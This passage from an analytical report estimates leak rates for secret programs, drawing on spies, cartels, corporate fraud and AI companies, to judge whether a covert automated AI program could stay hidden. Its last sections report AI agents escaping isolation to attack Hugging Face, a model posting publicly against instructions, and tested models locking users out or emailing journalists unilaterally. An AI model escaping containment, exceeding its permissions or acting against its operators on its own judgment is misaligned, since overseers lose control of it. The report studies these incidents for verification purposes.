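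For the smallest reference program, with 90 person-years, the limit is 3.3% per person per year, 40 times the rate at Los Alamos. Thirty people who were each 40 times as likely to leak as the Los Alamos staff would still have a 5% chance of getting through three years without a leak. The limit falls to 0.3% for the program of 330 people and to 0.03% for the program of 3,000. A program would need 3,600 person-years without a leak, or 120 years for 30 people, to show that its members were no more likely to leak than the Los Alamos staff (own arithmetic).

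The absence of leaks from a small program is therefore almost no evidence of how loyal its people are, and it gives a verifier very little reason to think that no program exists. If a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side is running a program of 30 people, and assumes the Los Alamos leak rate, three years without a leak should lower that estimate only to about 19%. If the suspected program had 3,000 people, the estimate should fall to about 0.01% (own arithmetic).

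Soviet intelligence spent years looking for an American biological weapons program that did not exist. President Nixon ended the program in 1969, and Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never located one between 1971 and 1992. Yet the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing such weapons, and Zilinskas thinks that Soviet officials explained the lack of evidence by supposing that Washington had moved the work to companies and universities. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army also used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that a covert program continued. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to expand, but a verifier that depends on leaks has to consider that some of them are planted.

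The rule of three gives a tighter limit for larger groups. Pasechnik was the first defector from any part of the Soviet program, so the 28,000 or so people outside Biopreparat, many of them in military institutes, had produced no known defector by late 1989. Over their 410,000 person-years, that implies a defection rate of at most about 7 per million person-years. But some of them did talk to colleagues. Zilinskas explains that military scientists told Biopreparat scientists some of the military's secrets while working together or in relaxed moments. Those remarks stayed among people with clearances until the Biopreparat scientists repeated them years later to foreign governments and historians.

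The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed a leak. Los Alamos looked far more secure in 1949 than it does now that historians have identified four spies there.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread in leak rates comes from headcounts that mix informed and uninformed people. Alibek's figure of 60,000 people covers research, development and production. The Soviet program was extremely compartmentalized, and even Biopreparat's managers knew nothing about the high-level decisions behind it. Counting only the experts on deadly pathogens raises the Soviet rate 30- to 60-fold. That count only approximates the informed group, because some experts may have believed that they worked on defense, while engineers and administrators may have known the truth.

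Some people who knew about the program were never on its payroll. The defector whom Kucewicz interviewed said that it was "quite well known in the Academy of Sciences". A verifier that counted only staff would have missed the people who told the Western visitor about the program in Moscow. Gerhardt was also an outsider, a naval officer who was not on the team that designed the bomb.

Fear and lack of opportunity probably explain much of the rest. Kucewicz's Western scientist said that his informants' lives "wouldn't be worth living" if the KGB traced them, and most of the emigrants stayed anonymous to protect friends and relatives still in the Soviet Union. Pasechnik defected on a trip abroad, but Soviet citizens could rarely travel. In the 1930s the staff of one Soviet germ-warfare laboratory lived in the cells of a former monastery and needed special permission to leave the grounds.

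Between Pasechnik's defection in late 1989 and the end of 1992, at least two more people defected from the program, including Alibek. If 60,000 people still worked in it, that is about 11 defections per million person-years, ten times the earlier rate (own arithmetic). The program had not grown, but the Soviet state had weakened and then collapsed, and its scientists could leave more easily. With so few defectors, the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute to the number of people who knew about the program.

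Democracies also punish people who leak state secrets. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona, described its weapons work to the British press. Israel abducted him and convicted him of treason in a closed trial, even though he had mainly confirmed what many people already believed. A state that hid AI work in breach of a treaty could threaten leakers with similar punishment. It could also watch 30 people more easily than 3,000, which might lower each person's leak rate further.

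Leaders can also leak secrets, sometimes out of pride. In February 1938, ten years after the Soviet program began, the defense commissar Kliment Voroshilov declared in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas or bacteria if its enemies did. Western newspapers reported the speech, which revealed that the Soviet Union had such weapons. According to Zilinskas, the other leaders considered it a gross indiscretion. The secret police had not threatened Voroshilov into silence, because they worked for him and the other leaders.

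Leaks also depend on how hard foreigners try to find a secret, as they did at Los Alamos. The Wilson Center calls South Africa a major intelligence battlefield of the Cold War, and several Soviet-bloc services were working there at once. South Africa's high leak rate may therefore reflect Soviet interest more than the loyalty of South Africans. Britain and the United States also wanted to know about Soviet biological weapons, but they had little chance to recruit sources inside closed Soviet institutes.

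The programs in the table share the selection bias of Grimes's three scandals, and some of their secrets may never have come out. Zilinskas notes that Soviet documents on the offensive program remain classified and that none of the officers who ran it has talked about it except to deny it or its purpose. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the Russian military's biological laboratories had never been open to foreign inspectors. He wrote that outsiders could not tell whether offensive work continued there, so even for the best-documented program, some of the information needed to calculate a leak rate may still be secret.

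## Statistics on spies, cartels and corporate fraud

A single program has too few leaks to calculate a precise rate, but there are hundreds of known cases of spying, price-fixing cartels and accounting fraud. Economists have estimated how many corporate frauds were never detected, which nobody has done for state secrets.

### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or a closely related crime. Most were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died or bargained for a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them. Most of the 209 tried to pass defense secrets to a foreign government. The rest include people who leaked to the press, broke export controls on military technology or stole trade secrets.

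Authorities stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on. Of the other 155, 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for one to five years, and 56 for longer. Kendall Myers, who worked at the State Department, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years. Among those who began before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this decline heartening, but some of it would show up even if spies were as hard to catch as ever, because her data could not include a spy who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015.

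Money was the main motive for 44% of spies who began before 1980, 63% of those who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Loyalty to another country or cause rose to 35% in the last group. Spying paid badly, and at least 94 of the 209 received nothing.

About 58% volunteered, and more than half of the volunteers whose first step is known went to a foreign embassy. Of those who did not volunteer, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer and Cuban agent, recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years. People linked in this way do not leak independently, although Grimes's formula assumes they do.

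Some people without official access to secrets also got them through personal ties. When they began spying, 62 of the 209 spies held no security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Of these 62, 22 either relied on an accomplice with access or remembered classified information from an earlier job. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, worked in a bookstore and a bank and transcribed the notes her husband brought home.

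### Caught spies per person-year

Calculating a rate from these cases requires knowing how many people held clearances, but nobody counted them for most of the period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* describes that year's official total of 4.9 million as only the third ever prepared. For earlier years, the Federation of American Scientists (2011) cites estimates of about 4.2 million for 1983 and 3.2 million for 1993, while GAO's *Information and Personnel Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, gives estimates of 3.7 million for 1985 and 3.2 million for 1987. The number later peaked at 5.1 million and fell to just over 4 million in 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

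The table uses round averages based on these figures and counts only spies who held a clearance when they began (own arithmetic). The average for the years before 1980 is a guess.

| Began spying | Spies with a clearance | Clearance holders, average | Person-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 4 million (assumed) | 132 million | 0.4 in a million |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 3.7 million | 37 million | 1.4 in a million |
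| 1990–2015 | 37 | 4 million | 104 million | 0.4 in a million |
| All years | 138 | | 273 million | 0.5 in a million |

The overall rate is an eighth of Grimes's PRISM rate and about 1/1,600 of the rate at Los Alamos. If it applied to a covert program of 3,000 people, the chance of a leak over three years would be only 0.5%.

The rate more than tripled in the 1980s and then fell back. Herbig attributes the surge to young, low-ranking servicemen who wanted money and mostly failed. The screening system was much the same before and after, so the leak rate of a vetted workforce can change severalfold for reasons largely unrelated to its size.

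The figure of 0.5 in a million is far too low an estimate of p. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the government has not made public, and still more that nobody has uncovered. Her list also leaves out careless talk, most anonymous leaks to journalists, and clearance holders who confided in a spouse who kept quiet. Many clearance holders know little that a foreign government would want. In 2013 only 60% of them had access to classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2014).

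Herbig's figures suggest that people with Top Secret clearances, who had access to more valuable secrets, were roughly four times as likely to become known spies as people with lower clearances. About 1.4 million people held Top Secret clearances in 2010. If that number was typical of 1990 to 2015, the rates were 0.7 in a million for Top Secret holders and 0.16 in a million for people with lower clearances (own arithmetic). Either a larger share of Top Secret holders spied or investigators watched them more closely.

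Uncaught spies cannot explain the whole gap between the known rate of spying among American clearance holders and the rate at Los Alamos. If clearance holders had spied at the Los Alamos rate since 1947, there would have been about 227,000 spies, but Herbig found 138. It is much more plausible that most clearance holders, unlike the staff of Los Alamos, never had a secret worth stealing or never met anyone who wanted it.

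### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Companies that falsify their accounts also have to keep a secret from auditors, investors and regulators whose job includes looking for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), exposed fewer of these frauds than one would expect. Employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists working on large cases.

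To estimate how many more frauds went undetected, the same economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which began to collapse in an accounting scandal in October 2001, and the scandal brought down Andersen too. The firm had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients all needed new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for scandals.

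Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared Andersen's former clients with companies that had other auditors, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that a share f of companies commits fraud, whoever audits them, and that normal scrutiny finds a share d of those frauds. Investigators then find fraud at a share f × d of the companies with other auditors. If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients was intense enough to find every fraud, investigators find it at a share f of those clients. Dividing the first share by the second cancels f and leaves d.

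The sample included 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. For accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for reasons other than a clerical error, the ratio was 0.34, or 51 of Andersen's clients (14%) and 117 of the others (5%) (own arithmetic). For frauds that auditors detected, the ratio was 0.29, based on only 7 cases among Andersen's clients and 14 among the others. Two broader measures, SEC enforcement actions and securities lawsuits, gave 0.52 and 0.47. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two more, because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Their best estimate is that normal scrutiny finds a third of corporate frauds, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. Securities lawsuits implicate about 3.4% of large companies in an average year, so the true share committing securities fraud would be about 10%.

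The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and again found no significant difference. The later comparison also suggests that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, since no wave of discoveries followed at the other companies.

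The other assumption, that investigators found every fraud at Andersen's former clients, is almost certainly false. About a quarter of the clients that switched firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved too. If investigators found only 80% of the frauds, normal scrutiny finds 80% of a third, or about 27%, so the estimate of one third is an upper limit. More vigilance toward all companies after Enron would also make the estimate too high.

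This is a rare answer to Coady and Hagen's objection to Grimes, that nobody knows what fraction of conspiracies are exposed. It required a sudden, thorough search of a large group not chosen for its guilt, and a similar group that escaped the search. Secret state programs have had nothing equivalent. Venona, the decoding of Soviet cables, was also an unexpected and intense search, but it covered only people in contact with Soviet intelligence and had no comparison group.

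If state secrets came out as often as corporate frauds, with two similar programs staying hidden for each one exposed, Grimes's PRISM estimate of the leak rate would fall from about 4 to 2.3 in a million (own arithmetic). Recounting the people who knew about PRISM could change the estimate much more, raising it a hundredfold or more. But probably more than two-thirds of state secrets stay hidden, because no auditor, shareholder or class-action lawyer examines a secret weapons laboratory.

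### Who tips off the investigators

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 smaller frauds in 143 countries, all committed by people against their own employers. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before somebody detected it. Professional Security (2026), a trade magazine, reports that 43% of the frauds were detected through a tip. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

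Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the cases (own arithmetic), and most of the rest came out in ways that would not count as insider leaks. Almost a third of the tips came from customers and vendors, who correspond roughly to the support ring of a covert program. The survey includes only frauds that somebody found, so the 12-month figure does not cover those still running.

### Cartels

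A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Investigators can count the member companies, but not always the people in each who know about the agreement. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that an American cartel had at most a 13 to 17% chance of being indicted by federal authorities in a given year. They based this on how long the cartels in a large sample of Justice Department cases had lasted, using a model in which cartels form and end at random times but at steady average rates. At a constant 13 to 17% a year, the average wait for an indictment would be about six to eight years, and the chance of one within three years would be 34 to 43% (own arithmetic).

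Cartels that never reached court are missing from such data and may have lasted longer. Economists later modeled this bias and found it modest. In their corrected estimate, the average cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both. The chance of discovery alone must be lower, because some cartels fall apart when a member cheats on the agreed price.

The American Antitrust Institute (2014), an advocacy group, thinks that authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels. Converting this share of all cartels ever formed into a yearly chance requires assuming how long a cartel lasts. If a cartel lasts six years, a 25% chance of conviction over its lifetime is just under 5% a year (own arithmetic), a third of Bryant and Eckard's upper limit.

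These estimates average over cartels of all sizes, so they don't show whether a cartel of ten companies is exposed sooner than one of three. A larger cartel has more people who might talk, but its members also find it harder to agree on a price and easier to undercut it unnoticed, so it may end early without anyone exposing it. Even if large cartels ended sooner, that would be poor evidence about secrecy unless researchers separated the cartels that were exposed from those that collapsed on their own.

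Leniency programs, which promise immunity or a much lighter penalty to the first member that confesses, add another reason why size could matter. In the volunteer's dilemma, someone who expects a colleague to speak can stay silent and still get the benefit, but under a leniency program, a colleague who speaks first gets the immunity and leaves everyone else to be punished. If each of the other members has a 5% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one does is 10% in a cartel of three, 37% in a cartel of ten and 77% in a cartel of 30 (own arithmetic). Silence becomes riskier as the group grows, so the bystander effect should weaken or reverse.

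Confessions expose some cartels. In the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, an employee of Archer Daniels Midland came forward in exchange for immunity, and the FBI filmed the cartel's meetings. A cartel in another chemical, monochloroacetic acid, was discovered after the Swiss company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst. Clariant found evidence that the business had been fixing prices, and its managers, who had never agreed to keep this secret, told the authorities.

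Leniency's overall effect on cartels is less clear. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* examined why more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 formed and broke up, and found no significant impact from the adoption of a stronger amnesty policy. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because their members were impatient for profit. A study of prosecuted cartels cannot easily measure whether leniency scared other cartels into dissolving or kept them from forming.

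### Which rates could apply to a covert program

The rates for spies are per person, while those for frauds and cartels are per group. To make them comparable, the table assumes that 20 people share a typical corporate secret, which is a guess. For fraud, it uses Dyck and colleagues' finding that about a third of hidden frauds came to light in the 25 months they studied, equivalent to 18% a year. All figures are this report's own calculations.

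| Group | What the rate counts | Rate per million person-years | Chance for 30 people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders, 1947–2015 | Known spies | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| US Top Secret holders, 1990–2015 | Known spies | 0.7 | 0.006% |
| Los Alamos, 1943–1945 | Spies identified since | 830 | 7% |
| Cartels, if 20 people know | Indictment, upper limit | 7,000 to 9,300 | 47 to 57% |
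| Fraud at large companies, if 20 people know | Discovery by any route | 9,700 | 58% |

The corporate rates are the least reliable, because they depend on the guess that 20 people know the secret. If 100 people know about a typical cartel, its rate falls to between 1,400 and 1,900 in a million. Both rows also include discoveries that didn't involve an insider. If employees exposed the same share of large frauds as of the smaller ones in ACFE's survey, the leak rate for fraud would be about 2,300 in a million, less than three times the rate at Los Alamos.

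Even so, little of this carries over to a state program. A fraudulent company does not choose its accountants for their loyalty to the fraud, and it cannot imprison them for reporting it. The law protects whistleblowers, and the government wants to hear from them. In a covert state program, the government is keeping the secret, so any protection for a whistleblower would have to come from abroad. Corporate frauds and cartels also have victims who lose money and look for the cause. The corporate rates apply much better to a company that hides forbidden AI work from its own government, since its employees could report it to authorities who would welcome the information.

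The clearance statistics are a good match for a state program because they cover people whom a government has vetted, trained and threatened with prison. But vetting and monitoring are imperfect. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with one of the highest clearances, had to report his contacts with foreigners while working at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii. He altered his Chinese lover's name on the form to make it look like a man's, and gave her classified information on nuclear war plans and missile defense.

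The clearance rate needs two upward corrections before it could describe a small group that shares one valuable secret. If investigators find only a third of spies, as they do with frauds, the rate triples to 1.5 in a million. If the most sensitive secrets also attract four times as many spies as ordinary ones, it rises to about 6 in a million, and the chance of a leak from 30 people over three years is 0.05%. Both corrections are guesses, and the second could be far too small, because a foreign service that suspected a covert program would concentrate on the few people who knew about it. Soviet intelligence did this at Los Alamos, where the rate was more than a hundred times the corrected one. Most American clearance holders have never been the target of such an effort, so the clearance rate mainly measures how often people betray secrets when nobody is trying very hard to obtain them.

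## Leaks from AI laboratories, by people and by AI agents

Unlike most clearance holders, people at leading AI companies know things that rivals and foreign governments want very much. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company considers itself one of the most targeted organizations in the world, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. A covert program would employ the kind of people who work at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But these employees work on projects that the public knows about, and they can quit and criticize their employers without going to prison.

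### What employees disclose on purpose

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story "confused", but he warned of an industry race toward models that nobody can monitor. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes model designs as one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets.

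OpenAI opened an investigation. Security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and about a week later the company fired them. Investigators suspected that the leak had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. He denies it, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says it found a serious breach of trust and did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published evidence of who told The Information.

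The firings may have discouraged other people from speaking. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. A verifier that relies on employees' consciences would want them to have those conversations, and a state could punish them much more severely than OpenAI did.

Other employees have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. David Robinson quit his safety job at OpenAI later that month and criticized the company's "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Over the summer, Wang and employees of several major developers had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

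None of these people had to reveal a secret, because everyone knew what their employers were building. In a covert program, publishing the same resignation letter would be a leak, because it would disclose that the program exists. The warnings therefore suggest that fear of advanced AI could motivate leakers, as communism did at Los Alamos, but they are weaker evidence of how many people would act on that fear. Coxon risked his career, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace. A member of a covert program would risk prison, and the state would probably not have hired anyone known to hold such views.

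AI company employees can also keep a secret for a while, even when all of them know it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and had decided not to tell the public. The secret had stayed out of the press for the 15 months after that meeting.

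### Thefts and mistakes

The best-documented theft took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the pages to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after he began copying.

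Ding wanted to start a company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A former US defense official told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software more blatantly than people in similar cases. The jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that the Chinese government would benefit. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the theft, above the usual range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing.

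Someone who steals for profit does not necessarily help a verifier. Ding's information went to himself and his business partners, who had no reason to report it. If he had taken it from a covert program, a verifier would have learned of the program only by hearing about his sales pitch.

Prosecutors and the defense disagreed about how many people had access to the files. The defense argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In its 2024 indictment, the US Department of Justice claimed that Google had restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Each side had an interest in its claim, because information that a company does not protect is not legally a trade secret.

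The latest case came to light much faster. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, about two days after someone had installed it. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on October 9. He had no authority to attend meetings in the room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him, but no court has convicted him. The Indian Express reports that a member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he was often in touch, had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI told CBS News (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*) that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that determine how a model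 behaves), source code or customer data.

Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI assistant to search for meeting rooms, executives' calendars and documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Investigators also found that someone had used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about building such a recorder. An insider with an AI assistant can find scattered information quickly, but the searches leave a record that the employer can read. A covert program's security staff could read such records too.

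Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. In late October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached internal Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed only that the data included business contacts and basic user records. Like the copying of files from the Syrian official's computer, these intrusions were thefts rather than leaks, and a smaller program would give intruders fewer accounts to attack.

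Employees have also exposed information by mistake. Microsoft researchers published a link on GitHub, a website for sharing code, that was meant to give access to some AI models but also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, including more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz reported in 2023 that the link had been online for almost three years. In 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had posted an access key on the same site. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have queried unreleased models. In both cases one person's carelessness was enough to expose the information, and outsiders found the mistake before the company fixed it.

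### Leak rates at the companies

Leak rates estimated from these cases are very rough, because no company has published how many people knew each secret. The headcounts in the table are assumed, except the one Ding's lawyers gave. Each case is counted as a single leak by an insider (own arithmetic).

| Secret | People who knew or had access | Time until it came out | Rate per million person-years | Chance for 30 people over three years |
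|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chip documents, defense's count | 160,000 | 22 months | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| Google's chip documents, specialists only | 1,000 (assumed) | 22 months | 550 | 5% |
| The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI | 400 (assumed) | 15 months | 2,000 | 16% |
| Astra's design, small group | 300 (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | 3,300 | 26% |
| Astra's design, large group | 3,000 (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | 330 | 3% |

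The rate in the first row is close to Grimes's PRISM rate and has the same flaw, since few of the 160,000 people would have had any use for the documents. The other four rates are between 0.4 and 4 times the Los Alamos rate, which is some reason to think that rate was not just a result of wartime communist sympathies.

This is not a strong reason, since I chose secrets that had come out, and AI companies keep many others. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, that they may never release some of them, and that the public knows very little about this. Counting any such systems that the press has never reported would lower the rates. The harsher penalties of a state program would also lower them, but counting any spies who have not been caught would raise them.

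### Whether narrower access has reduced leaks

OpenAI began restricting information well before the events of 2026. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its controls and staff vetting, and that fears of copying by the Chinese company DeepSeek had sped up these changes, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees needed specific clearance to join a project, a practice called *information tenting*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* explains that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with others admitted to it. The company also kept internal systems offline unless it had explicitly approved a connection.

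Five people familiar with the matter told reporters in late 2026 that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in a single repository. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. Hacktron's researchers reached that shared repository. Its size and complexity might once have made an intruder give up, but AI agents can now search it. Wang describes a smaller lapse in access control. She says that she asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's email and that it had still not done so nearly a year later.

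No one has published a count of leaks before and after these changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the number fell, but leaks clearly did not stop. The Astra story, the Hacktron intrusion and the recorder all came more than a year after the tenting reports, and Alfozan joined the company in the same month as those reports. But the information had also become more valuable and more people were trying to get it, so there might have been more leaks without the tents.

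Restrictions also slow research down, as they did at Los Alamos. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one person familiar with the matter, which suggests that its leaders had come to accept some loss of speed. Anthropic gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as employees, but withholds model architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high. A state running a covert program would have no reason to admit outside evaluators, and no competitor could hire away staff whom its strict rules might annoy. For both reasons, leaks from commercial laboratories overstate what a verifier could expect from a covert program.

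### Agents that expose their developer

Older secret programs could leak only through people and physical traces. An AI program can also leak through its *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, because they can do things that outsiders notice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. A public post can expose a program if its content or the account behind it points to the developer.

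In the more serious incident that month, between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR's investigation, published in August, found about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another and about 700 that joined the attack.

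The most useful fact for a verifier is that the victim noticed within days, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. No human at OpenAI had decided to disclose anything, so loyalty, vetting and threats could not have prevented the discovery. But the public learned whose agents they were because OpenAI traced them and said so. The operator of a covert program would stay silent, and outsiders would have to work out the source themselves.

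Most victims may not be able to do that. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, OpenAI reviewed its systems after the Hugging Face incident and found other cases, including one in June in which a model retrieved internal files and credentials from a system of Services Australia, a government agency. Around the start of October, OpenAI reported that it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized access tied to its systems. According to Geo News, such a notice does not always mean that confidential information was accessed. If most of these organizations needed a notice, they had probably either missed the activity or failed to trace it. So OpenAI's agents left traces at more than 100 organizations, and the best-known case became public because one victim was alert.

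The risk of a leak through AI agents can be estimated per session, rather than by counting each agent as another member of the informed group. As an invented example, suppose a covert program runs 100,000 agent sessions a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something that outsiders detect and trace. The chance of exposure is then about 10% a year, the same as for 120 people at the Los Alamos rate (own arithmetic). If the program had 30 human members, most of its risk would come from its agents.

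The comparison fails in two ways. Agents are copies of the same model and likely to behave alike, as the 700 did, so thousands of agents are not thousands of independent chances of a leak. As in the earlier example of shared loyalty, a program might have agents that almost never break out or agents that do so repeatedly. The risk also depends on the operator's precautions much more than a human leak rate does. After its incidents, OpenAI tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and temporarily paused some training and testing of its most capable models. A covert program could keep its agents on computers with no outside connection, so only a person or a physical object could carry anything out.

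Agents that cannot reach the internet also cannot use outside software, data and services, so a program that wants the fastest possible research might accept some risk and connect them. Commercial developers have accepted that risk, knowing their agents might misbehave. Isolation can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to confine reached Hugging Face. How well a state would confine its agents is unknown, but it would have stronger reasons than OpenAI to succeed.

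Agents can also cause people to leak. Coxon described METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and he resigned days after it appeared. A covert program might keep a similar incident secret from outsiders, but the 30 people inside would know about it. The leak rate of a research core may therefore rise suddenly when its own systems do something alarming, which the constant-rate model cannot represent.

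### Models that report wrongdoing

An agent could also expose a program deliberately. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's tests and risks) describes tests in which the model was placed in invented scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When the model had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it frequently took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing evidence to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

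Later tests showed that these reports can be unreliable. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI system plays out scenarios with another to see how it behaves, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Some models tried to report acts that were explicitly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. How often they did so depended on how much freedom the scenario gave them and whether the company's leaders were involved. A verifier that received tips from AI agents would have to expect false ones, and would have trouble telling a real agent's report from a forgery.

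Developers are also trying to prevent such reports. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave. It accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. For now, it asks Claude to rule this out, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. These reasons concern mistaken reports, but the same training would also keep a model silent in a covert program, and the operators of such a program could train for silence without sharing Anthropic's concerns.

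An agent would also have to recognize the violation. In the tests, the model could read files that contained evidence of wrongdoing. An agent that improves a training method inside a covert program may never see anything about a treaty, much like the workers at Oak Ridge, who were given only a cover story about what their plant produced. If the agent does find out, it still needs a way to tell someone outside. A human researcher can tell someone at home, but an agent on a disconnected computer can only tell the people who run the program.

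## How many people would know about a covert automated AI program

No leading AI developer operates with only a few dozen people. The smallest team Baker and colleagues counted, GPT-4's, had 287 named contributors. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short news summary, puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026, many of whom do not do research. Scher estimates that the technical staff of the frontier companies number in the thousands, and that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier research. A program of 30 would need AI to replace nearly all of the people who do this work now.

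### How much of the research AI does now

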